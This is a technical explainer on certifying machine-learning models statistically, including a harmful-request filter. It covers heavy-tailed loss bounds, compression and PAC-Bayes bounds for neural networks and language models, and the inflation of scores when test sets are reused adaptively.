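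### Why the test cannot confirm the assumption

All these bounds require the developer to supply b, σ or m_p. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses a 1956 theorem to show that estimating the mean is impossible unless a limit on some moment is known beforehand. A limit estimated from the same 3,000 costs can be far too low. In the example where 0.1% of requests cause M dollars of damage, the true variance is about 0.001 × M², but after a clean test the sample variance is zero. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* has a theorem that lets the developer measure part of the second moment on the sample, but the formula also includes the true second moment, for which the developer still has to assume a limit.

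Hammouda and colleagues show how much precision is lost when σ is unknown. They define a number α between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the variance that comes from observations of moderate size. The best possible confidence interval has length σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)), up to a constant factor, as if the sample contained only nα observations. For a filter that causes a fixed amount of damage in one request out of 2,000 and none otherwise, α is about 0.0005 at δ = 5%. The 3,000 tests are then equivalent to 1.5 observations, too few for a useful interval.

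The developer can't learn α from the data either. Hammouda and colleagues construct two populations that share the same bell curve and differ only in a rare component. For 200 observations and δ = 5%, this component makes up 1.5% of the population, or three observations on average, so about one sample in twenty contains none of it. Such a sample looks like well-behaved data with a small variance, whichever population it came from. An interval that has to be valid for a small α must therefore be long even when the data come from an easy distribution. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) similarly concludes that when some observations are missing, intervals valid for every distribution with a given maximum variance can't become shorter if the tails are light.

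A limit on the tail therefore has to come from outside the sample. A contract may cap the payout, an account's balance may limit the loss, or the developer may design the score with a maximum value. A good fit to the 3,000 observed costs is poor evidence about the tail, because the fit mostly reflects ordinary requests, while the expected harm may depend almost entirely on requests that were not in the test.

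### Clipping and thresholds

The easiest way to get a bound is *clipping*, which changes the loss so that any damage above a threshold t counts as t. For t = $10,000, a clean test bounds the average clipped damage at about $10 per request, with no assumption about the tail. However, a request that causes $10 billion of damage then counts the same as one that causes $10,000. If a contract limits the developer's liability to $10,000 per incident, the clipped loss is what the developer pays, but the people harmed can still lose more.

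If the developer also trusts an upper limit m₂ on the second moment of the loss, they can add back a bound on the average excess above the threshold t. A loss exceeds t by at most (loss)²/(4t), so the excess averages at most m₂/(4t).

*Thresholding* goes further and discards the size of the loss on both sides of a threshold. As with graded scores, the developer counts any loss above the threshold as a failure and uses the exact test-set bound. The developer can certify several thresholds at once by dividing δ among them.

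A bound on how often large losses occur doesn't need a threshold chosen in advance. After testing 3,000 requests, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of requests cause a larger loss than the largest one observed, because the chance that all 3,000 miss the worst 0.1% is just under 5%. How much larger those losses could be remains unknown. For severe harms, reporting a certified bound on how often losses exceed a stated threshold is more honest than reporting an expected loss, which depends on an assumption about the tail that nobody can check.

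### Robust estimators

Another option is to estimate the expected loss with something less sensitive to extreme values than the sample average. Holland divides each loss by a scale s, applies a function ψ that flattens large values, averages the results and multiplies by s. For losses that are never negative, ψ(u) is u − u³/6 up to u = √2 and stays at 2√2/3, about 0.94, beyond that. With a second moment m₂ = 1, n = 3,000 cases and δ = 5%, Holland's formula sets s to about 22.4. A loss of 5 then counts as 4.96, and a loss of 1,000 counts as 21.1. The resulting upper bound on the expected loss has a margin of √(2 m₂ ln(1/δ)/n), the same as in the one-sided inequality for the plain average.

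Holland's PAC-Bayesian theorem for this estimator also assumes a finite third moment and a limit on the risk of every model. If r_ψ(Q) is the robust estimate averaged over the posterior, it reads

R(Q) ≤ r_ψ(Q) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ½ ln(8πm₂/δ²) + m₂ + ν − 1 ] / √n + terms of order 1/n

The dependence on δ is logarithmic, and the rate is 1/√n if ν stays small. But the KL is no longer under a square root, so for 3,000 cases, a KL of 50 and m₂ = 1, the margin is about 1.0 before adding ν. The term ν compares the true risks of the prior's models with their robust estimates, so computing it requires knowing the true risks. Holland also warns that ν may grow with n and make the rate worse than 1/√n. This makes the theorem more useful for designing learning algorithms than for issuing certificates. Holland suspected that PAC-Bayesian bounds for heavy tails would always need some concession of this kind,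 but the later one-sided results avoid it for non-negative losses.

*Median-of-means* is simpler. The developer splits the 3,000 losses into, say, 25 blocks of 120, averages each block and takes the median of the 25 averages. For m₂ = 1 and δ = 5%, a result of Eshima and colleagues gives a margin of 0.15, about three times that of the plain average. Robust estimators add little to an upper bound on a non-negative loss. They are valuable when an estimate must be neither too high nor too low, because one extremely large loss can push the plain average far too high.

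They can also give a false sense of safety. If 12 of the 25 blocks contain a disaster, the median still comes from a block without one. So when disasters are rare, the estimate leaves them out, and only the margin, which depends on the assumed m₂, allows for them. Hammouda and colleagues similarly point out that an insurer's few catastrophic claims belong to the population, and that removing them as outliers changes the quantity being estimated.

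### Smoothing a language model's predictions

For log-loss, the developer can remove the problem at its source by changing the model. Let V be the number of words in the model's vocabulary (strictly, of tokens, which may be parts of words). The *smoothed* model mixes the original probability p(w) of each word w with a small share α of the uniform distribution:

q(w) = (1 − α) p(w) + α/V

Every word now has a probability of at least α/V, so the log-loss is at most ln(V/α). The probability is also at most 1 − α + α/V, so the log-loss is at least −ln(1 − α + α/V). The difference between these limits is

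ln( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

For a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 1%, this is about 15.4. Smoothing raises the loss on any word by at most −ln(1 − α), or about 0.01, because q(w) is at least (1 − α) p(w).

The words in a document depend on one another, so the independent cases are documents. A document's average loss per word lies within the same limits. With 3,000 documents and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 2.2% of the range of 15.4, or about 0.34 per word. A smaller α changes the model less but widens the range, though only logarithmically. In this example, the sum of the margin and the most that smoothing can add to the loss is lowest when α is about 2%. The developer has to choose α before seeing the test data, or divide δ among several values of α.

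Published bounds for large language models use this smoothing, so their certificates cover the smoothed model, not the original. If the original model gives the correct word a probability of one in a trillion, its loss is 27.6, but the smoothed model's is at most 15.4. The certificate therefore understates how badly the original model does when it is confidently wrong. The smoothed model is also unsuitable for generating text, because at α = 1% a 500-word answer would contain about five words picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

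Some models need no smoothing because their design limits the raw scores they convert into probabilities. If every score lies between −30 and 30, the log-loss is at most 60 + ln V, or about 70.8 for the same vocabulary. The bound then applies to the original model, but the margin for 3,000 documents rises to about 1.6 per word.

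## Bounds achieved for neural networks and language models

Until 2017, nearly every bound computed for a deep neural network from its training data was vacuous. That year, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound on a version of MNIST with the ten digits sorted into two classes. They searched for the posterior that minimized the bound, so the bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from that posterior. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, then obtained non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet networks after compressing them with off-the-shelf methods.

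Later bounds were much tighter, largely because they used learned priors. These priors gave a bound of 2.8% for the randomised MNIST classifier and 16.6% for the compressed CIFAR-10 network. All these bounds apply to a randomised or compressed version of the network rather than the one someone would deploy. Most bounds for language models have a further limitation, which is that they measure how badly the model predicts the next word, not how often it fails.

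### From code length to prior weight

A compression bound is an Occam bound in which a model's weight depends on the length of its compressed description. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that assigns strings of bits to models, such that no model's string is the beginning of another's (a *prefix-free* code). A model h whose string has L(h) bits gets the weight 2^(−L(h)). That is the probability that a long series of coin flips starts with h's string. No series can start with the strings of two different models, so the weights add up to at most 1, as the Occam bound requires. Since ln(1/P(h)) is now L(h) ln 2, the bound becomes

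kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ [ L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / n

Only the coding scheme has to be fixed before the developer sees the data. The developer can train and compress the model in any way, and these choices affect the bound's complexity penalty only through the length of the compressed model.

The description has to be short compared with the number of examples. For a classifier that makes no errors on 3,000 training examples, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires a description of at most 217 bits. A network with 100 million parameters takes 400 million bits even after each parameter is rounded to four bits. Non-vacuous bounds for large networks therefore require huge datasets, drastic compression or both.

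Zhou and colleagues also proved, in the other direction, that networks which overfit more need more bits to describe. A short description is therefore evidence about why a network generalises, as well as something that can be used to calculate a bound.

### Documents or tokens as data points

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds for pretrained language models. The researchers smoothed the predictions to cap the log-loss and made the models compressible with SubLoRA, a method that lets training change a model only through small add-on matrices, and only along a limited number of directions. They counted each document as one data point.

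This leaves too few data points for large models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) states that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A non-vacuous bound then requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades its performance.

A later paper by Lotfi and others, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points*, counts tokens instead. Let X₁, …, X_D be the training text as one long stream of tokens. The *token-level risk* of a model is

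R = (1/D) Σ E[ loss on X_k | X₁, …, X_(k−1) ], summed over k from 1 to D

Each term is the average loss the model would have if the actual text up to position k were kept and the next token were drawn again from the distribution of real text. For a model fixed in advance, the difference between this average and the actual loss is zero on average, whatever text came before. The running total of these differences is a *martingale*, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but may base each stake on earlier results. Azuma's inequality gives such totals essentially the same guarantee that Hoeffding's gives for independent losses. The code-length weights then extend the result to a model trained on the stream. The bound can therefore use the number of tokens, often billions, as n without assuming that tokens are independent.

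However, token-level risk is a weaker measure, because it covers new continuations of the training text but not new documents. For the filter, the equivalent would be having people relabel the same 3,000 requests. If every context had only one possible continuation, drawing the next token again would change nothing, so a model that had memorised the corpus would have a perfect token-level risk but might still be useless on new text. Finzi and colleagues think good token-level predictions should lead to good predictions of full sequences, but acknowledge that nobody fully understands the link.

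### Bounds that improve with model size

Azuma's inequality allows for the largest possible loss at every token, although most losses are far smaller. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that uses the measured variation of the losses instead. Let C be the description length per training token, L(h) ln 2 / D, plus a negligible term for the confidence level. Their bound is

R ≤ r + C ln V + v√C + √(2C) + g

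Here r is the original model's training loss and V is the vocabulary size. The number v measures how far the loss on each token differs from the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. The term √(2C) accounts for smoothing, and g is the increase in training loss from rounding the parameters. R is the token-level risk of the rounded and smoothed model.

*Compute-optimal* training, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. At three bits per parameter, C is then about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the bound in this case exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). With a typical training loss of 2 nats, the bound is 3.8, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7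 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing evenly among about 45. The bound rules out a model that merely memorised its training text, but not a model far worse than the actual one.

The bound was computed at 99% confidence for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The parameters were rounded to four bits, and the largest model was left out because rounding failed on it. The bound improved with model size, since both the variation in the losses and the increase in loss from rounding fell. However, the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), together come to about 2.0 nats at four bits per parameter, and they stay the same for every model size unless larger models can be stored in fewer bits per parameter.

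Finzi and colleagues argued that larger models need fewer bits per parameter. They estimated that the information a model absorbs from its data grows roughly as the square root of its number of parameters. But the estimate did not come with a valid code, so it could not support a certificate.

### Describing the training run

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, supplied the missing code. Their method describes how to train a model instead of listing its parameters. A student and a teacher start out identical, and the teacher trains on real text. At each step:

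1. The student generates candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
2. The teacher picks one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the starting point, the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher or the real text. Each number takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, so few bits are needed where the two models agree. The length of the code depends on how much the student learned, and only indirectly on the student's size. For compute-optimal models, it is around one bit per parameter. Larger models need fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach a given loss.

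Qiu and colleagues used this code length in the bound of Finzi and colleagues. They trained models on two billion characters from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, which they split into single characters. The bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With 20 characters per parameter, the bound for the largest model was 0.26 nats above its training loss. On FineWeb, a larger web collection with ordinary tokens, they computed bounds for models with up to a billion parameters. For compute-optimal models, the bound was lower than four-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not degrade the model.

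The code's length also tracks overfitting. As a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its code kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data. A parameter count would not show this, because it stays the same throughout training.

The certificate covers the student, which was trained only on text it generated, and not the teacher, which was trained on real data. Calculating the code length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Producing the code would take far longer, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so Qiu and colleagues calculated only an upper limit on its expected length. This is legitimate because the bound requires only that a code of that length exist. The actual length could exceed the limit, though they estimate that for a model of 100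 million parameters the excess is below 1% with 99% probability. A strict certificate would have to include the remaining 1% probability in its failure level.

### Unmodified networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds for 30 standard ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, as their developers released them. Than and Phan divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how evenly the images spread over the regions. ConvNeXt Large, one of the best classifiers tested, has a training error of 3.8% and a test error of 15.6%. Its bound at 95% confidence is 40.5% with randomly placed regions and 30.3% when the regions come from clustering ImageNet's validation images, which are held-out data.

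This theorem can't be correct as stated. For a given set of regions, the term it adds to the training error is the same for every network. With the validation-based regions, that term is 26.5 percentage points for both ConvNeXt Large and ResNet50, an older and weaker classifier. Suppose someone replaces every ImageNet label with a random one of the 1,000 classes and trains a network until it has memorised them all. Its training error is zero, so the bound is 26.5%, but its true error is 99.9%. The theorem places no restriction on the network that would exclude this case.

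The mistake is in a step of the proof that holds the trained network fixed and then treats the training images as independent draws. The images are not independent given the trained network, because training fitted the network to them. Choosing a prior after seeing the data is the same mistake. Applying the formula to images not used in training would avoid the problem, but those images could then serve as an ordinary test set.

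Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a valid way to certify an unmodified network. They first certify a simpler surrogate model h, then limit how often it disagrees with the target network f. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two must give different answers, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f and h disagree ]

Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels. The developer runs both models on fresh unlabelled examples, counts the disagreements and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the count. The bound for the target f is this disagreement bound plus the bound for h, and its failure level is the sum of their failure levels. f can train on all the labelled data, because its complexity doesn't enter the calculation.

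The table gives their results at 99% confidence for a small network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%.

| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples it did not train on | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed description | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |

For comparison, a bound based on the size of the network's weights was about 300 million percent on MNIST. The best surrogate was trained on a random part of the labelled data and its bound was computed from the rest, so it is an ordinary test-set bound. The compressed and PAC-Bayesian surrogates also started from networks trained on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate barely improved on the network it started from.

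A weak surrogate h loosens the bound twice, because each case that h gets wrong and the target f gets right counts both in the error of h and as a disagreement. Even with unlimited data, the bound can't fall below 2R(h) − R(f). The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 15.0%, so this limit is about 24%, four times the target's actual error.

The method also gave bounds, though looser ones, for language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here the loss was a graded score with a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT, a small language model, had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, close to the maximum.

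A more practical use may be replacing one model with another. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the same two review classifiers to four bits and bounded their disagreement with the originals at about 2%. Adding that figure to an existing bound on the original's failure rate gives a bound for the four-bit version, with no new labels.

The unlabelled examples must come from the population over which the failure rate is measured. The filter's failure rate covers only harmful requests, and picking those out of ordinary traffic requires the labelling that the method is meant to save. The method would suit a developer who wants to bound the filter's error rate over all traffic.

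### What a test set would give instead

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, compute bounds for two pretrained language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, without changing their parameters. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's internal state using a few active features from a large dictionary. Their bound depends on how many of these features the data activate. With 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens, the bound is 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. These bounds apply to smoothed predictions, which spread half of the probability evenly over the vocabulary.

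Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the same sequences would give a tighter bound. Its margin would be less than 0.1 bits, which would put the bounds for both models below 8 bits. They use the longer method because it relates the model's performance to its internal structure.

For the other recent results, the last column of the next table shows what a plain test-set bound would give at the same confidence level. The bounds for the two token-level results use Hoeffding's inequality and assume 3,000 held-out documents and 1% smoothing. The bounds for the classifiers use Clopper-Pearson and assume that the error on the held-out images equals the reported test error.

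| Result | What the certificate covers | Published bound | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, Pythia | Rounded, smoothed model; next-token loss | Training loss + at least 2.0 nats | Test loss + 0.44 nats |
| Qiu and colleagues, OpenWebText | Smoothed student; next-character loss | Training loss + 0.26 nats | Test loss + 0.26 nats |
| Bazinet and colleagues, MNIST | Unmodified network; failure rate | 1.79% | 0.68%, with 10,800 labels |
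| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Unmodified network; failure rate | 17.36% | 6.4%, with 9,000 labels |
| Than and Phan, ConvNeXt Large | Unmodified network; failure rate | 30.3% (invalid proof) | 15.9%, with 50,000 labels |

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the number of labels is the number of images that Bazinet and colleagues set aside to measure disagreement. Labelling those images and testing the target on them would have given a bound less than half as large.

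The case for a test set is even stronger for language models. The bound of Qiu and colleagues uses nearly five billion characters of training text, but a test-set bound matches it with 3,000 held-out documents, which a developer can easily set aside. The test-set bound also covers new documents and applies to the deployed model, apart from the smoothing. Unlike the token-level bounds, it requires the documents to be independent draws from one distribution.

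Neither kind of bound on next-token loss provides much information about safety. A model can predict text extremely well and still answer harmful requests, and no known formula converts nats per token into a rate of harmful answers. The filter's developer would learn nothing about its miss rate from a bound on the pretraining loss of the language model inside it.

Bounds from training data are therefore rarely the best way to certify a model, except when labels are so scarce that holding some back would noticeably harm the model, or when unlabelled examples are plentiful and a good surrogate exists.

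The bounds are more successful as explanations. The code lengths of Qiu and colleagues are strong evidence that large language models learn far simpler functions than their parameter counts would allow. But the explanation is incomplete. It applies directly only to the student model, and Finzi and colleagues point out that measuring a model's low complexity from its training curve doesn't explain why it is low.

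## Test sets used more than once

A test-set bound is valid only if the test data did not influence which model the developer certifies. Developers often break this condition without noticing, by testing many versions of a model on the same test set and keeping the one that does best.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate filters on the same 500 harmful requests. Each filter has a true failure rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the others'. A typical candidate misses 25 requests. The best one misses about 11, which gives an ordinary 95% upper bound of about 3.6%, below its true failure rate of 5%.

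Each bound is valid on its own, because a candidate gets a false bound only if it misses 16 requests or fewer, which has a probability of 3.4%. But with 1,000 candidates, about 34 will have false bounds, and the developer picks the filter with the fewest misses, so its bound is almost certain to be false.

The *Bonferroni correction* fixes this by dividing the failure level δ equally among the m candidates, as in the Occam bound with equal weights. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the *union bound*). With 1,000 candidates, the corrected bound for 11 misses in 500 is about 6.0%, which is above the true 5%.

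With Hoeffding's inequality, the corrected margin is √( ln(m/δ) / (2n) ), so the number of test cases needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of m. Blum and Hardt prove in *The Ladder* (2015) that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because even for models fixed in advance, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log m / n) in the best model's reported score.

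The union bound holds whether or not the candidates' errors are related, but it is looser than necessary when the errors are similar. If all 1,000 candidates were copies of one filter, each would miss about 25 requests. No correction would be needed, so the bound would be 6.9%, but Bonferroni raises it to 9.9%. A developer with many similar candidates, such as successive checkpoints from one training run, does better to pick a few finalists on separate data and correct only for those.

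An auditor who wants to refute a vendor's claim has the opposite problem. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) considers a vendor who claims that some rule on a fixed menu lets a classifier accept at least 90% of inputs and err on at most 10% of those. The auditor must show that every rule on the menu fails. This requires no Bonferroni correction, because if the claim is true, some particular rule meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly refute the claim only by misjudging that rule. But a long menu still requires more data, because some rule will look good by luck. When each rule accepts inputs whose confidence score falls in any of up to K intervals, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to K. It is smaller when the rules must accept most inputs. In simulations with K = 4, the menu added 4.4 times as much data to the required sample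 when rules had to accept 50% of inputs as when they had to accept 90%.

### When the results shape the next candidate

The Bonferroni correction requires the list of candidates to be fixed before the test. In practice, a developer looks at the score, changes something and tests again, so the next candidate depends on the test data. This is called *adaptive reuse*. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began to study it formally in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

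An attack by Blum and Hardt shows how much adaptive reuse can inflate a test score. The attacker creates 1,000 classifiers that answer by coin flip on a test set of 10,000 cases, each with two possible answers. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best is about 51.6%. The attacker then reverses every answer of the classifiers that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test set, though its true accuracy is still 50%.

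After the inversions, each classifier is right on about 50.4% of the test cases, so a typical test case gets about 504 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. This small average lead makes the majority right on 60% of the test cases. On new cases, each vote still has a 50% chance of being correct. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring classifiers instead of inverting them, which would give about 57% on the test cases here.

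A developer might try to correct for this by counting the vote as the 1,001st candidate. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin for 1,001 candidates is 2.2 percentage points, so the developer would certify a true accuracy of at least 57%, which is false. The union bound covers the 1,000 random classifiers because they were fixed before anyone scored them, but the vote was built from their scores. Each of the 1,000 test results determined whether one classifier was inverted, so 2^1000 different votes were possible. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 18.7 points, which is valid but guarantees only an accuracy of at least 41%.

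Reporting scores to fewer decimal places does little to stop the attack, because it uses only whether each score is above or below half. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places. According to Blum and Hardt, the rounding would have to be as coarse as 1/√n for n test cases to matter, which is one percentage point when n is 10,000.

An analyst can also make this mistake in good faith, by checking each variable on held-out data and then using the same data to score the classifier. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 random variables, none of them related to the label. The simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into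 a simple classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. Choosing when to stop training by watching the test score, or rewriting a prompt to improve that score, carries the same risk.

### How much the feedback reveals

The harm from reusing a test set depends on how much the developer learns from it. Dwork and colleagues show that if b bits are enough to describe all the feedback so far, there are at most 2^b possible next models, and a union bound over those models is valid. In the vote example b is 1,000, but it is often much smaller.

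Suppose the filter's developer wants to certify a failure rate of at most 1% on the 3,000 requests, and learns only whether each version passes. The developer changes the filter after each failure and stops at the first pass or after 20 attempts. Each attempt can follow only one sequence of results. The fifth, for example, can only follow four failures. The 20 versions can therefore be treated as a list fixed in advance, and a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates is valid. The correction lowers the number of misses allowed from 20 to 15.

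Reading the misses loosens the bound far more. Suppose the first version misses 15 requests, the developer reads them and rewrites the filter once, and the new version blocks all 3,000. The ordinary bound of 0.10% for a clean run no longer applies. A valid bound is still possible because the filter that the developer would write after reading any particular set of 15 requests doesn't depend on the other 2,985. There are about 10^40 such sets. Dividing δ among them, and among the possible numbers of misses, gives a bound of 3.4%. This is worse than the original filter's 0.77%, even though the new filter is probably better. A clean run on 90 fresh requests would give a slightly lower bound.

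### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to use fresh data for every round. A developer with 30,000 requests can split them into ten sets of 3,000 and test each new version on an unused set. If the developer stops at the first version that passes, each round should get a tenth of δ, and a test with no failures then gives a bound of 0.18%. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Several methods are designed to need less data by limiting what the developer learns from each test.

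Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits what the developer learns from the test set. For each new model, it compares the error on the training data with the error on the test set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the developer sees only the training error. If they differ by more, the developer sees the test error with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. It also adds noise to the comparison, which makes the procedure differentially private. In the experiment with 10,000 random variables, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

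Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, which need only the best score so far. It publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of one percentage point, it can publish at most about 100 improvements, however many models people submit. All the feedback therefore fits in a short description, and a union bound over the possible feedback histories still gives a useful guarantee. The majority-vote attack largely fails, because each new record makes the next one less likely and the attacker doesn't see the scores of submissions that set no record.

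In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the Ladder and reduced its error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). The protection is weaker if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a required sample size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) describes Guess and Check, an algorithm that splits the data in two. Any method may use one part to guess the answer to a query and a margin of error. The algorithm then checks the guess against the other part, the holdout. If the guess is close enough, the developer sees only the guess. Otherwise, the developer sees a rounded answer from the holdout, and all later checks become stricter because some information about the holdout has leaked.

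With a holdout of 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives the holdout answer a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points at the first query. After 999 successful checks, the margin is 3.0 points. If one of those checks had failed and the algorithm had released an answer rounded to the nearest percentage point, the margin would be 4.0 points. How much the margin grows therefore depends mainly on how often the developer overfits.

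The next table shows how many test cases each proven guarantee requires to keep every answer within five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. For the Ladder, the guarantee covers only the best score so far. The row for noisy answers uses a bound from Rogers and colleagues for adding bell-curve noise to every answer. The Thresholdout row allows a budget of 10.

| Method | 50 queries | 1,000 queries | 1 million queries |
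|---|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | 1,500 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| Fresh cases for every query | 76,000 | 2.1 million | 3.5 billion |
| Noise on every answer | 95,000 | 410,000 | 15 million |
| Ladder | 260,000 | 350,000 | 540,000 |
| Thresholdout | 51 million | 69 million | 112 million |

Among methods that allow adaptive queries, using fresh data for each query needs the least data for 50 queries but is impractical for a million. The amount of data Thresholdout needs hardly grows with the number of queries, but few developers could supply even the initial amount. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much looser values that carry no guarantee. Rogers and colleagues describe the failure of such bounds to beat simple sample splitting as a major obstacle to their adoption.

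Guess and Check has no row in the table because the amount of test data it needs depends on the queries. In simulations with up to 40,000 queries, it did better than simple baselines such as sample splitting when the test set had at least about 2,000 cases. It also answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for added noise allowed. However, only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were adaptive, so an analyst who asked more adaptive queries could cause more failed checks.

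None of these methods suits a filter that should rarely fail. A margin of five points is useless when the failure rate is 0.5%. Reducing the margin to half a point multiplies most of the figures in the table by 100, and the Ladder's by about 1,000. Guess and Check can use tighter margins for rates near zero, but they still widen with every query. A safety certificate is better based on a *certification set*, which the developer uses only once, after finishing all experiments on other data.

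### What happened to real benchmarks

Researchers have used some public test sets thousands of times, so the theory suggests that scores published on them could be badly inflated. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

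Recht and colleagues argue that adaptive reuse is an unlikely cause. If it were the cause, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. They lost less than earlier models, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images, and they concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals.

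*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) reported a similar result, finding little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Teams repeatedly checked their progress on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Competitors knew this, so they had a reason not to overfit the public test set. A developer who needs a low failure rate on one particular test set has an incentive to overfit it.

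In the most direct measurement, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings of *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, and compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a smaller paraphrase-recognition task. On CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same setting in almost half of the runs.

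This experiment provides little evidence about adaptive reuse, because the 30 random settings did not depend on any test result. They formed a pool fixed in advance, which is exactly the case the Bonferroni correction covers. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search is a weak test and that the experiment leaves out the cumulative effect of many groups reusing one test set over the years.

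The correction also raises the bound only slightly. Suppose the best of 30 settings makes 453 errors on 10,000 test images, about the error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model in the study. The ordinary 95% bound is 4.9% and the corrected one is 5.2%. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report openly when they tune on the test set. For a certificate, researchers must also report how many settings they tried, since the correction depends on that number.

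### A correct ranking with wrong failure rates

These studies are reassuring mainly about how models rank. When Fregonara and colleagues chose every model's settings on the test set, the scores all rose by similar amounts, so the order barely changed and the same model always came first. But a stable ranking doesn't rule out inflated scores, since an equal rise in every score leaves the order unchanged.

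A certificate requires an accurate failure rate, not just an accurate ranking of models. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested made errors on 1.6% of the original images and 4.5% of the new ones, so its failure rate nearly tripled even though it remained the best model. Recht and colleagues attribute the increase to the new images rather than to reuse of the test set, and they are probably right. Whatever the cause, a regulator who had accepted the model because its error rate was below 2% would have been wrong about the new images.

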